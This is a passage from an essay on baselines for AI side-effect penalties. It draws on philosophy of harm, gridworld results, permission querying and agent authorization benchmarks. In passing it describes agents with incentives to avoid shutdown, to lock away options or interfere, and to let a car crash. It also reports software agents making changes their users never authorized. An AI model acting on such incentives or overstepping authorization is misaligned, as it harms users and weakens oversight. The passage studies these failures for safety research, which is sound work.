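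In a simpler version, a robot's auxiliary goal has a value of 2 in the hallway and 5 next to a tool cabinet. The robot's task has a reward of 10 and takes it past the cabinet. With a penalty weight of 1, it incurs a penalty of 3 on approaching and 3 on leaving, so its total is 4. Suppose it can also put a timed lock on the cabinet, which reduces the goal's value to 1 everywhere until the robot has finished its task. It then incurs a penalty of 1 for the lock and none for walking past, since moving no longer changes the goal's value. Its total is 9, so it would use the lock as long as doing so reduced its reward by less than 5.

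Armstrong calls such an agent time-inconsistent because it would accept a loss now to restrict its later choices. Someone who noticed this could charge the agent for restrictions that bring it no other advantage. The robot accepts a loss to remove the option of using tools it never intended to use, only because the penalty depends on what it *could* do.

The starting-state and initial inaction baselines lead to the same behavior, because the robot is closer to the cabinet than it was, or would have been, in the hallway. Armstrong later concluded that resetting the baseline at every step is not the cause of this behavior. Attainable utility is the highest reward the agent could collect, and this maximum depends on which actions are available. Penalties that depend only on the current state and its baseline, without such a maximum, are ordinary rewards and give the agent no reason to restrict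 itself. He adds that if a designer describes a locked cabinet as a different state instead of a smaller set of actions, the agent formally counts as time-consistent but still locks the cabinet.

The deviation measure therefore causes this fault. Counterexamples about harm would not have revealed it, because a penalty on a person's predicted welfare contains no maximum over the agent's own options.

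### Repairing the reward or the reset point

Initial inaction works better as a baseline in the red light and door examples, and the stepwise baseline works better in the vase example. One proposal, described earlier, keeps initial inaction and rewards the agent in every state where the task is complete. The agent then brakes at the light and closes the door, and it leaves the vase off the belt if the reward is large enough. Lindner and colleagues list three drawbacks, of which the incentive to avoid shutdown is the most serious for a capable agent.

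Krakovna suggests another repair for tasks with rare rewards: use the initial inaction baseline, but restart the imagined inaction from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. In the vase world, the agent earns its 50 points at step 1. From then on, the vase is also off the belt in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for putting it back. The car earns nothing until it arrives, so its baseline remains the parked car and the agent brakes. The method still needs rollouts at each reset and at the end of the episode. Without them, the agent could collect a reward while a vase is falling and avoid the penalty for breaking it.

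The repair depends on when the agent earns rewards. An agent that earns a reward at every step resets its baseline at every step, which gives it the stepwise baseline. Even one extra reward can undo the repair. Suppose the car earns 1 point at a checkpoint between accelerating and the light. With the rollout at the reset, it incurs the penalty of 6 there, and the moving car becomes its new starting point. Running the light then gives $11 - 6 = 5$ and braking gives 4, so it runs the light again.

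Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could undo any of its effects that are not consequences of reaching the goal. Taking the vase off the belt keeps it unbroken, so the agent may not undo that effect. The agent may close the door it opened on the way to the shop, because arriving there is not what caused the door to be open. This method requires a causal graph of the environment and a task with a distinct goal, and they leave tasks without one as an open problem.

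The stepwise baseline has a practical advantage over these alternatives, because the agent can calculate it from the previous state alone. For initial inaction, the agent also has to know how much time has passed, which complicates standard training methods. Krakovna suggests comparing with one randomly chosen state from the inaction rollout, or comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout once, at the start. The single comparison requires a model of everything the agent might do, not just of its noops.

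### Choosing another reference action

A more recent generalization keeps the step-by-step comparison but replaces the noop. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a rule assigns a reference action $a_0(s)$ to each state $s$, and the penalty for action $a$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0(s))\big|$$

Each $q_i$ is a score from an overseer, which may be a smaller AI model, a simple safety rule or any other source of numbers. The reference action can be doing nothing, the action with the least harm on some known measure, or the action on which the overseers' scores vary least.

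At the red light, a designer could make braking the reference action. If the overseers score braking 0 and hitting the pedestrian −6, running the light has a penalty of 6 at the moment when the agent can still stop. Whether accelerating also has a penalty depends on whether the overseers assume the car will brake later. If they do, the agent gets 9 for braking and 4 for running the light, the same as with initial inaction.

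Because the formula uses absolute differences, it penalizes an action even if every overseer rates it above the reference. In the poisoned drink case, the agent therefore still has a reason not to knock the glass away if the reference is to stand by. It has a reason to knock the glass away if that is the reference, but only because the designer has already decided what it should do.

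## Can a normal or default course of action replace inaction?

In the red-light case, a designer could avoid the problem with inaction by using braking as the baseline. Using a standard course of action as the baseline might also deal with omissions, which an inaction baseline never penalizes.

### Omissions

If an agent takes a noop at every step, the actual state is always identical to the inaction baseline, at least in a world without chance events. Unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility are all 0 when they compare a state with itself, so the agent incurs no penalty, however its environment changes.

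Some philosophers accept the matching verdict about harm. Immerman considers an owner who neglects his dog, which many people would call harming it. On the counterfactual comparative account, whether the neglect is a harm depends on what the owner would have done otherwise. If he would have abused the dog, the neglect counts as a benefit. On Immerman's worse-than-nothing account, the neglect is not a harm, because the account covers only what people do to others, not what they fail to do. He argues that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm. Treating neglect this way also preserves the intuition that harming is worse than failing to help, other things being equal. If you are supposed to be watching your niece at the beach and you ignore her while she drowns, that is extremely bad, but drowning her would be worse.

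Immerman can rely on other parts of ethics to explain why neglect is wrong. A designer can rely on the task reward to discourage neglect only if the reward covers it. Suppose a household robot has always fed the dog, and its owner gives the robot a reward only for clean floors and then goes away. The dog's welfare will be 10 if the robot feeds it and 2 if nobody does.

| Baseline | Feed the dog | Leave it hungry |
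|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, penalty on all changes | $8\beta$ | 0 |
| Doing nothing, penalty on decreases only | 0 | 0 |
| Feeding the dog as usual | 0 | $8\beta$ |

Neither inaction penalty gives the robot a reason to feed the dog, and the penalty on all changes gives it a reason not to. Only the penalty based on its usual behavior gives it a reason to feed the dog.

Failing to give someone a benefit is a harder case. In Ben Bradley's Golf Clubs case, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. (In the version discussed earlier, Batman took back clubs that Robin already had.) Bradley objects that the counterfactual account wrongly implies that Batman harms Robin, since failing to benefit someone is not harming them. Hanna replies that the Joker harms Robin a little by preventing a benefit, just as you would harm a patient by stealing the medicine that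 someone was bringing her. But the Joker affects Robin only by changing Batman's mind, and Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin. So Hanna concludes that if the Joker's persuasion harms Robin, Batman's change of mind harms him too.

The initial inaction baseline gives different results for the two. If the Joker had done nothing, Robin would have got the clubs, so the Joker would incur a penalty. If Batman had done nothing from the start, he would never have bought the clubs, so he would incur no penalty for keeping them. That seems sensible for golf clubs, but an agent that collects a patient's medicine and then leaves it in the van also incurs no penalty for the decline in her health, provided nobody else would have fetched the medicine.

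### Taking over a moving car

Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues hold that a baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the AI system harms neither its environment nor itself. Stopping is usually safe for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a highway. At every moment of the drive, the stepwise baseline compares the car's action with letting go of the wheel. The initial inaction baseline has the same problem if a human hands over control while the car is moving.

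Suppose the car crashes at the first step unless the agent steers, the trip takes 20 steps, and arriving earns 50 points. The passenger's welfare is 10 while she is safe and 0 after a crash. With an initial inaction penalty on all changes, the agent incurs a penalty of $10\beta$ at every step on which she is unhurt, so a safe trip is worth $50 - 200\beta$. Doing nothing is worth 0, so if $\beta$ is above 0.25, the agent does best to let the car crash. With a penalty on decreases only, the agent steers, but only to earn the 50 points. If the passenger cancels the trip halfway and the reward disappears, the agent's objective gives it no reason to keep the car on the road.

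*Low impact agency* (2023) uses a similar example, a car about to go round a curve, to argue against what it calls the future inaction baseline, in which the agent does nothing from now on. It also considers a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for the next $\tau$ steps and compares it with $\tau$ steps of inaction. This gives the agent a reason to undo temporary effects within those steps, such as an open door, but it can still miss damage that appears afterwards. The compromise also doesn't solve the problem with the car, which would leave the road if the agent did nothing for the length of a curve.

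Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the world in which nobody ever turns the agent on, works better here. If nobody had turned it on, the human would have kept driving and the passenger would be safe. The agent therefore receives a penalty of $200\beta$ for letting go of the wheel. The comparison is less clear when an agent has done a job for years. If nobody had ever turned it on, the company using it might have kept its human drivers, bought another system or closed down.

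### What usually happens and what people expect

The normal-course account uses the normal course of events as the baseline instead of inaction. Robert Nozick used this comparison in his essay *Coercion* (1969) to separate threats from offers. A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would be in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, philosophical accounts of coercion since then have typically compared the victim's situation with a baseline. An account of harm can apply the same comparison to acts instead of proposals.

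"Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and the two can differ. Nozick gives the example of a slave whose owner beats him every day, whatever the slave does. The owner says he will not beat him tomorrow if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave would otherwise be beaten, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should beat or own him. Nozick judges the proposal against whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

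The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that what is normal is often unstable. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, summarizes his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The merchant's customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer, not threatened them.

The table applies three versions of the normal course of action to harm, assuming that morality forbids pollution and beatings but allows merchants to set their prices and neighbors to stop doing favors.

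| Case | Usual course | Morally expected course | Whichever the affected person prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner beats the slave again | no harm | harm | harm |
| A factory releases its usual waste | no harm | harm | harm |
| A merchant raises his prices | harm | no harm | harm |
| A neighbor stops doing a daily favor | harm | no harm | harm |

Using the usual course as the baseline gives the wrong verdict in every row. Nozick's rule corrects the first two verdicts, because the slave and the people living near the factory prefer what morality requires, but it doesn't correct the others, because customers prefer the old prices. Using the morally expected course gives the right verdict in all four rows, but only because the assumptions above already specify what people owe one another. The next section considers whether obligations can provide a baseline for an agent.

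### Default policies for agents

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that when an agent is driving on a winding road, the baseline should be following the road, not doing nothing. The car then stays on the road in the baseline instead of crashing, so spilling coffee on the seats counts as damage. They add that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. A default of following the road does not apply to a robot in a kitchen, so a designer would need a new default for each task.

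The default must also include the right safety rules. In the red light example from the previous section, the agent earned 10 points for arriving, lost 6 for hitting the pedestrian and lost 1 for braking. Suppose the default is to follow the road at a steady speed from the start of the trip.

| Default policy | Run the light | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the road at a steady speed | 10 | 9 |
| Follow the road and stop at red lights | $10 - 6 = 4$ | 9 |

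These totals assume a penalty on decreases only. With the simpler default, the car also hits the pedestrian in the baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty for hitting her and runs the light. The longer default prevents this, but it requires the designer to think of red lights in advance, which an impact penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

Training a simple policy and using it as the default would avoid writing the rules by hand, but the policy would copy the habits in its training data. If most of the drivers in that data exceeded the speed limit, speeding would be part of the default.

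### Filtering out what would be lost anyway

The default policy in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* has a more limited purpose. Krakovna, Orseau and their co-authors replace the penalty with an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. In their experiments, each future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every future task that requires the vase to be intact.

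By itself, this reward creates the interference incentive defined earlier. The agent can earn more of it by departing from the default policy, for example by taking a diner's food before he eats it, even if this doesn't help with its current task.

To remove this incentive, the authors compare the agent with an imaginary second agent that has followed the default policy since the start. Both try to complete the same future task from wherever they are, and whichever finishes first waits for the other. The real agent earns its reward only when both have finished. Let $V_i(s) = \gamma^{N_i(s)}$, where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to complete task $i$ from state $s$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. In a deterministic world, one without chance events, the extra reward in state $s_T$ is then

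$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta\, D \sum_i F(i)\, \min\big(V_i(s_T),\; V_i(s'_T)\big)$$

Here $s'_T$ is the state of the second agent, $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $D$ is 1 at the end of the run and $1 - \gamma$ before that. If the diner has eaten the food in the second agent's world, $V_i(s'_T)$ is 0 for every task that needs the food. The real agent then gets no reward for those tasks, whether or not it has taken the food.

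The paper proves that this removes the interference incentive in every deterministic world. At each step, the agent's reward for a task is the smaller of two values, one of which is $V_i(s'_T)$, so it is at most $V_i(s'_T)$. The agent would earn that amount by following the default, so no policy can earn more of the extra reward than the default policy does.

This argument does not require the default to be harmless. If the default policy empties a tank of waste into a river every day, the extra reward alone never makes stopping worthwhile. The step that prevents the agent from taking the diner's food also removes any reward for leaving the river cleaner than the default would.

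The proof does not cover worlds with chance events. Suppose the default is to stay in one place while a person enters the room, and the person knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The designer wants the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and not to break the vase in the other 90%. An average over both possibilities can't produce both behaviors. The agent has to know which case it is in, and according to the paper, it is unclear how to arrange that outside a simulator, where the random numbers can be fixed.

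### The future-task experiments

The experiments compared four agents in gridworlds: one with no extra reward, one with a reward for keeping the starting state reachable, and two with the future-task reward, with and without a default policy. In the sushi world, the agent can interfere by taking a longer path to the goal, which moves a dish off the conveyor belt. In the vase world, a vase stands on the shortest path, and in the box world, the quickest route pushes a box into a corner. In two more worlds, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent collects two or three coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them.

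The table gives the average number of unwanted behaviors per episode over the last 1,000 episodes. "Exact" agents calculated the value of each future task with a lookup table. "Approximate" agents used a small neural network that estimates how valuable any state is for reaching any goal.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
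| Keeping the start reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with default, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, no default, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with default, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Among the exact agents, only the one with a default policy avoided every unwanted behavior in the four worlds where it ran. Its calculation ran out of memory in the world with three coins. The network agents caused more side effects, but adding the default policy reduced interference in the sushi world from 0.64 to 0.05. The default policy made no difference in the other worlds, probably because nothing there moves unless the agent moves it, so there are no losses to filter out.

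These results are more useful than those of the earlier gridworld experiments because a designer could choose $\beta$ the same way without a hidden performance score. In the earlier experiments, researchers picked the weight with the best hidden score. Here they tried eight weights and chose the highest that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the network agents.

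But the default policy in all these experiments was the noop. The agents learned its effects from their own experience, and the paper leaves the choice of any other default to future work. The experiments support filtering out losses that would happen anyway, but they don't test whether following the road, or any other active default, would work. The method also shares a fault with the initial inaction baseline. In a deterministic world, it creates the same incentives as discounted relative reachability with a penalty on decreases, which made agents put the rescued vase back on the belt.

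### Harmful routines and ended favors

An active default creates two problems of its own, which parallel the cases of the slave owner and the merchant. To illustrate the first, suppose a factory normally releases 5 units of waste a day, an agent takes over its operation, and the penalty is $\beta$ per unit of difference from the baseline.

| Daily release | Idle factory, all changes | Usual 5 units, all changes | Usual 5 units, increases only |
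|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0 | $5\beta$ | 0 |
| 5 units | $5\beta$ | 0 | 0 |
| 7 units | $7\beta$ | $2\beta$ | $2\beta$ |

If the default is the factory's usual release, the agent can pollute that much without penalty. Similarly, the slave's usual beating is no harm on the usual-course version of the account. If the penalty covers all changes from the default, the agent incurs a penalty even for cleaning up. An idle factory as the baseline avoids this but has the other faults of inaction.

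To illustrate the second problem, suppose a household robot has carried an elderly neighbor's groceries upstairs every day, which is worth 1 unit a day to her. The robot's owner now wants it to spend that time on other work, which earns a reward of $r$ a day. If carrying the groceries is the default, the robot receives a penalty of $\beta$ a day for stopping, so it does the other work only if $r > \beta$. With an inaction baseline, there is no penalty for stopping. Like the merchant's customers, the neighbor is worse off than she has become used to being, but the robot has only stopped doing her a favor.

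Hanna would probably accept that ending a benefit can count as harm. Discussing a version of Golf Clubs where Batman intends to give Robin a lot of money, he grants that Batman's change of mind may cause a large harm, but denies that a large harm always gives someone a strong reason against the act. A designer can't separate the size of a harm from the strength of the reason against it with a formula that multiplies the size of the loss by $\beta$, because a larger loss then always gives the agent a stronger reason.

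Updating the default over time doesn't solve either problem. Suppose the default is whatever the agent did $n$ days ago. If the agent starts releasing $h$ extra units of waste every day, it incurs a total penalty of $n\beta h$ over $n$ days, and then the new level becomes the default. If it ends a favor worth $b$ a day, the total is $n\beta b$. A small $n$ lets the agent end favors with little penalty, but it also lets it start polluting with little penalty, and a large $n$ discourages both. The formula treats the two changes alike because it depends only on the size of the change and how long ago it happened.

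Updating also gives an agent that expects to stop helping the neighbor someday an odd reason not to start. If it helps for $k$ days and then stops for good, the total penalty for stopping is $k\beta b$ when $k$ is less than $n$, and $n\beta b$ otherwise. The agent can reduce this penalty by stopping after fewer than $n$ days, but it can avoid it completely only by never starting.

### Default or desirable?

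"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" answers the complaint that defaults can be bad. Its baseline policy represents "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action". The baseline filters out events that the agent does not cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. On this view, if doing nothing has a bad outcome, that outcome is not a side effect of the agent's actions. Lindner and colleagues, by contrast, want the baseline to be safe.

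The two views suit different cases. If a person is about to drop her own vase, the default should include the broken vase, because penalizing an agent for the breakage would give it a reason to control her. In such cases, the default should be what would happen anyway, good or bad. This is close to Immerman's position on the neglected dog, since any duty to help would have to come from another part of the agent's objective.

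The reply is weaker when the default is a way of acting. The factory's 5 units of waste reach the river only because the agent keeps the factory running. They are effects of the agent's actions, so we can't ignore them on the grounds that the agent didn't cause them. The same is true of a car that follows the road through a red light. An active default therefore has to be acceptable as well as usual, and its designer has to judge whether it is.

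### Choosing the default in advance

A recent proposal from insurance makes that judgment separately for each type of action. Hao-Hsuan Chen, a risk-management researcher at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, wants software agents to incur a charge before they carry out risky actions that affect the outside world, such as making a payment, sending an email or changing a database. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) compares each action with a safe default, the action that serves the same intention while committing the least to the outside world. The default is to save a draft instead of sending an email, simulate a trade instead of making it, and draft a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice.

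Let $L_a$ be the eventual loss if the agent takes action $a$, let $L_{a^0}$ be the loss if it takes the safe default, and let $\rho$ be a measure of risk. The charge is

$$\max\big(0,\; \rho(L_a) - \rho(L_{a^0})\big)$$

The agent has a fixed budget for these charges. If a cautious estimate of the next charge exceeds what is left, the system blocks the action, carries out the default instead or asks a human. Chen proves that, if the estimates are high enough with a given probability, the total charge for the actions the system carries out stays within the budget with at least that probability. A contract fixes the safe defaults before the agent starts, so its operator can't see a charge and then pick a default that reduces it.

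This avoids the two problems with routines. Suppose a company's agent has sent misleading emails every day for a year. The default for the next one is still to save a draft, so sending it still incurs a penalty. If the agent stops writing a newsletter that people enjoy, it takes no action that affects the outside world, so it incurs no penalty.

The agent is still not charged for omissions. Suppose it has to warn a customer about a dangerous product, and the risk is 2 if it sends the warning and 9 if it saves the warning as a draft, which is the default. The difference is $2 - 9 = -7$, so the charge for sending the warning is 0. The charge for saving the draft is also 0. Chen states that the system does not subsidize actions that reduce risk, so the charging scheme gives the agent no reason to prefer sending the warning.

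The approach also requires every action to have a harmless version. Actions in office software often have one, such as a draft, but a car can't go round a curve without actually steering. Chen's proofs assume that the contract already specifies a safe default, and Lindner and colleagues call finding one for continuous control an open problem. They suggest basing a safe policy on expert knowledge, but note that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

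### A separate baseline for performance

A designer can also keep the inaction baseline for measuring side effects and use another comparison to judge whether the agent does well enough. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy propose such a comparison. Their *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ is the total reward, by the designer's real preferences, that the world would produce if nobody deployed the agent. Their *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the total reward from a course of events unrelated to those preferences, such as a world whose contents are arranged at random. They call a performance $V$ *$\eta$-catastrophic* if

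$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

where $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, any performance no better than not deploying the agent meets the condition. At 1, the agent must have done at least as badly as if it had undone all the benefits that people had built up.

They calculate these values for a 48-by-48 gridworld in which the state starts fairly close to the best square because of past human effort. If nobody deploys the agent, people keep moving the state closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from how good the starting state already is and 3.7 from the improvements people go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0.

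A deployed agent in this world can stay where it is. If it does so forever, the state never improves and the agent's performance is 4.1, so it is $\eta$-catastrophic for every $\eta$ up to $3.7/7.8 \approx 0.47$. An inaction penalty on the same behavior would be 0. The two results differ because deploying the agent takes control away from the people who were improving the world. Similarly, the passenger in the moving car loses a human driver when the agent takes the wheel and does nothing.

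This comparison identifies omissions that an impact penalty does not, but it requires the designer's real preferences. Marklund et al. assume the designer could specify these given enough time, and they model the designer's uncertainty about them. That is enough for their analysis of when misaligned agents would be catastrophic, but an impact penalty is supposed to help during training, when the designer has not yet specified those preferences.

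## Can entitlement or permission serve as the baseline?

The morally expected course of action worked as a baseline in the examples only because they relied on assumptions about what people owed one another. With an entitlement baseline, the designer states explicitly what the agent owes people, or at least what it may do, and penalizes only departures from that.

### Doing the moral minimum

The clearest version is the *moral minimum account*, which Immerman rejects. Its baseline is the case where the agent meets every obligation and does no more. Knight could do the moral minimum by nodding calmly at Phil, ignoring him or wishing him a pleasant day. Choking Phil would fall short of it, and donating a kidney to him would go beyond it.

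Phil would have been better off with a nod, so the choking harms him on the moral minimum account, as it does on the worse-than-nothing account. The two accounts differ about the neglected dog. Its owner has a duty to feed it, so the moral minimum includes feeding it. Immerman also notes that the moral minimum account can't cover harm from a falling tree branch, because a branch has no duties. This hardly matters to a designer, who needs to judge only the agent's actions.

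Immerman's main objection is a case he calls Dog Attack. An angry dog runs up to attack his toddler, and he can stop it only by throwing a rock, which injures the dog's shoulder. As a parent, he is obligated to throw the rock, so the dog is no worse off than if he had done the moral minimum. The account therefore implies that he did not harm the dog, which is plainly wrong. Immerman concludes that harm and obligation are independent. When a police officer answers a complaint by saying that he was only doing his job, he excuses the harm without denying it.

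The account can also imply harm where there is none. Suppose Immerman promises his spouse that he will do something nice for his in-laws, and he falls a little short. He has broken an obligation, but he has still helped the in-laws. An account based on what the *recipient* is entitled to might avoid this verdict, since he made the promise to his spouse. It is less clear that such an account would help with Dog Attack, where the verdict would depend on whether an attacking dog is still entitled not to be hurt.

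Suppose a robot is looking after the toddler, and either a small stone or a large rock would stop the dog. The welfare numbers are made up, and each penalty counts only decreases.

| | Small stone | Large rock | Stand by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's welfare | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Toddler's welfare | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Inaction penalty | $2\beta$ | $7\beta$ | 0 |
| Moral minimum penalty | 0 | $5\beta$ | $8\beta$ |
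| Permission penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inaction baseline correctly implies that the stone harms the dog, but it gives the robot a reason to stand by. The moral minimum baseline wrongly implies that the stone doesn't harm the dog, but it gives the best incentives of the three. The last row assumes a rule that permits the robot to throw things at attacking dogs. The rule doesn't require the robot to act, so the robot incurs no penalty for letting the dog bite the child. The robot also has no reason to prefer the stone to the rock.

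### Where the obligations come from

The moral minimum penalty works in this example because somebody has already decided that the robot should throw the small stone. That person weighed the dog's injury against the child's, which is the kind of comparison a harm penalty was supposed to make.

Philosophers know a stricter version of this problem. Defining harm by obligations is circular if a duty to do no harm is supposed to explain some of those obligations. Immerman doesn't think this necessarily rules out the definition, because people want an account of harm for other reasons too. A designer can also use such a definition, provided that someone specifies the obligations separately for each setting.

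The formula from Richens and colleagues measures harm by comparing an action with a chosen default, so an obligation can affect the result through the choice of default without appearing in the mathematics. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, and having them would be worth 1 to him. If Alice is a friend who was thinking of buying him a present, the natural default is to give him nothing, and the harm is 0. If she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is to hand over the clubs, and the harm is 1. The only difference is that the clerk owes him the clubs, and the designer has to know this to choose the default.

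An obligation can also be the wrong default. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the drug. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the harm is 0, as in Dog Attack. We have to compare the drug with no treatment to find out whether it harmed the patient.

Most impact measures avoid entitlement or permission baselines because these baselines require so much human judgment. Krakovna and colleagues want to discourage side effects without listing every possible disruption or defining disruptions by features chosen in advance. They accept that such lists can be enough for an agent in a narrow range of environments, but expect them to scale badly to more complex and varied ones.

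### Asking what the agent may change

One way to reduce the work is to have the agent ask only about the permissions it needs. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), describe the environment by its features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features and must not change others. It treats every feature it is unsure about as forbidden until the user says otherwise. It then looks for the highest-reward policy among those that never visit a state where a forbidden or uncertain feature differs from its initial value.

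In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes go through a closed door, and two of them also involve moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot must ask before taking any of these routes. It doesn't need to ask about a third box or another door, because no route that could turn out to be best would change them.

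If the robot can ask only one question, it chooses the one with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose it already has a permitted route worth 4, a route over a carpet would be worth 9, and one through a door would be worth 7. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and the door would have been allowed, which gives a regret of $7 - 4 = 3$. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is forbidden and the carpet would have been allowed, which gives a regret of $9 - 4 = 5$. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

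Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested their method for finding the best question on 1,500 randomly generated six-by-six grids with ten carpets each. It matched an exhaustive search in question quality and ran faster, but no real users answered the questions. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers try to find a permitted policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

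Permissions can also have conditions. For example, the robot might be allowed to open a door if it closes the door before the run ends. This condition would give the shopping agent from earlier sections a reason to close the front door behind it, which the stepwise baseline did not.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) classifies this method as constraining the agent's actions, separately from methods that minimize deviations from a baseline. But the rule compares features with their initial values, so it uses the starting state as a baseline for everything the agent may not change. The agent would therefore have to stop a child who is about to break a protected vase. The restriction is also absolute, so no reward can justify even a tiny forbidden change. And once the user allows the robot to dirty a carpet, it can do so to save a single step.

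### Inferring what people want from what they left

An agent might not have to ask if its surroundings already show what people care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that starts work in a room where Alice has been going about her business. A vase in the middle of the room is still intact, so Alice probably avoided it on purpose.

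Their algorithm considers possible reward functions for Alice, described by weights $\theta$ on features such as broken vases. It assumes that she usually picks good actions for her goals but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of the state $s_0$ that the robot finds is the sum over every history $\tau$ that could have led to it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

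The algorithm looks for the $\theta$ that makes $s_0$ most likely, subject to a prior. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's inferred reward and the reward its designer specified.

Suppose Alice would leave the vase whole on 99% of her trips across the room if she cared about it, and on half of them if she didn't. After one trip, the vase is about twice as likely to be whole if she cares. After ten trips, it is about 900 times as likely ($0.99^{10}/0.5^{10}$). If no trip ever takes her near the vase, it stays whole whether or not she cares, so the robot learns nothing from seeing it whole.

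Shah and colleagues compared this method with two penalties in small gridworlds. One penalized changes in features from the starting state. The other was undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline.

| World | Specified reward alone | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct route | failed | passed | passed | passed |
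| Toy train running on a track | failed | failed | passed | passed |
| Apples that Alice has been picking | failed | failed | failed | passed |
| Train needs a battery, reward covers this | passed | passed at low weights | passed at low weights | passed |
| Train needs a battery, reward omits this | failed | failed | failed | passed |
| Vase far from Alice's route | failed | passed | passed | failed |

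The starting-state agent broke the toy train immediately to stop its location from changing. The battery worlds show the main advantage of inferring preferences. Putting a battery in the train is a side effect that Alice wants, but both penalties discouraged it. In the last world, the robot broke the vase because it knew where Alice had started and that she had no reason to go near the vase. When the robot was unsure of her starting point, it avoided the vase because it also considered histories in which she had walked past it.

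Shah and colleagues gave the robot an exact model of its world and chose the features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state. This tests whether an agent can learn a task, which is easier to check than whether it has learned everything it should leave alone.

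Preferences also differ from entitlements. If a factory has polluted a river for years, an agent that sees the river could infer that people don't mind the waste, even though those living downstream had no say. Shah and colleagues point out a different gap, which is that their algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there. They also suggest that when the inferred preferences conflict with the specified reward, the robot could tell Alice and ask her about it, which would combine their method with questions like those above.

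### Unauthorized changes in software

Several recent tests of software agents use a permission baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark specifies a set $A$ of changes that the user has authorized. If $W$ is the set of changes that the agent successfully made, the *collateral damage* is

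$$W \setminus A$$

that is, every change in $W$ that is not in $A$. ($A$ also includes a few routine bookkeeping changes.) If the user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and it also cancels the series, the second cancellation is damage. If the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email and two emails fit the description, $A$ is empty, because the agent should ask which one the user means. Forwarding either email then counts as damage, even if the agent guesses correctly.

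In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, eleven language models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. The collateral damage rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and 8.4% otherwise. According to the paper, the collateral damage score measures "authorization noncompliance, not realized harm".

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. For each task, they list specific forbidden actions, and a run fails only if the agent takes one of them. SABench instead counts any change that isn't on its list of permitted ones, so it would catch an agent that finds a new way to cause damage, which AuthorizationBench could miss.

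For tasks with files, AuthorizationBench compares the final state with the starting state. Like the temporal account of harm, this comparison can count changes the agent did not cause, such as colleagues' edits in a live folder. AuthorizationBench therefore also records the agent's file operations, and SABench takes its list of changes from the agent's tool calls. Comparing states also misses some harms. Disclosing information can hurt someone without altering anything, so *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) counts unauthorized requests separately from lasting changes.

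### One file or a hundred

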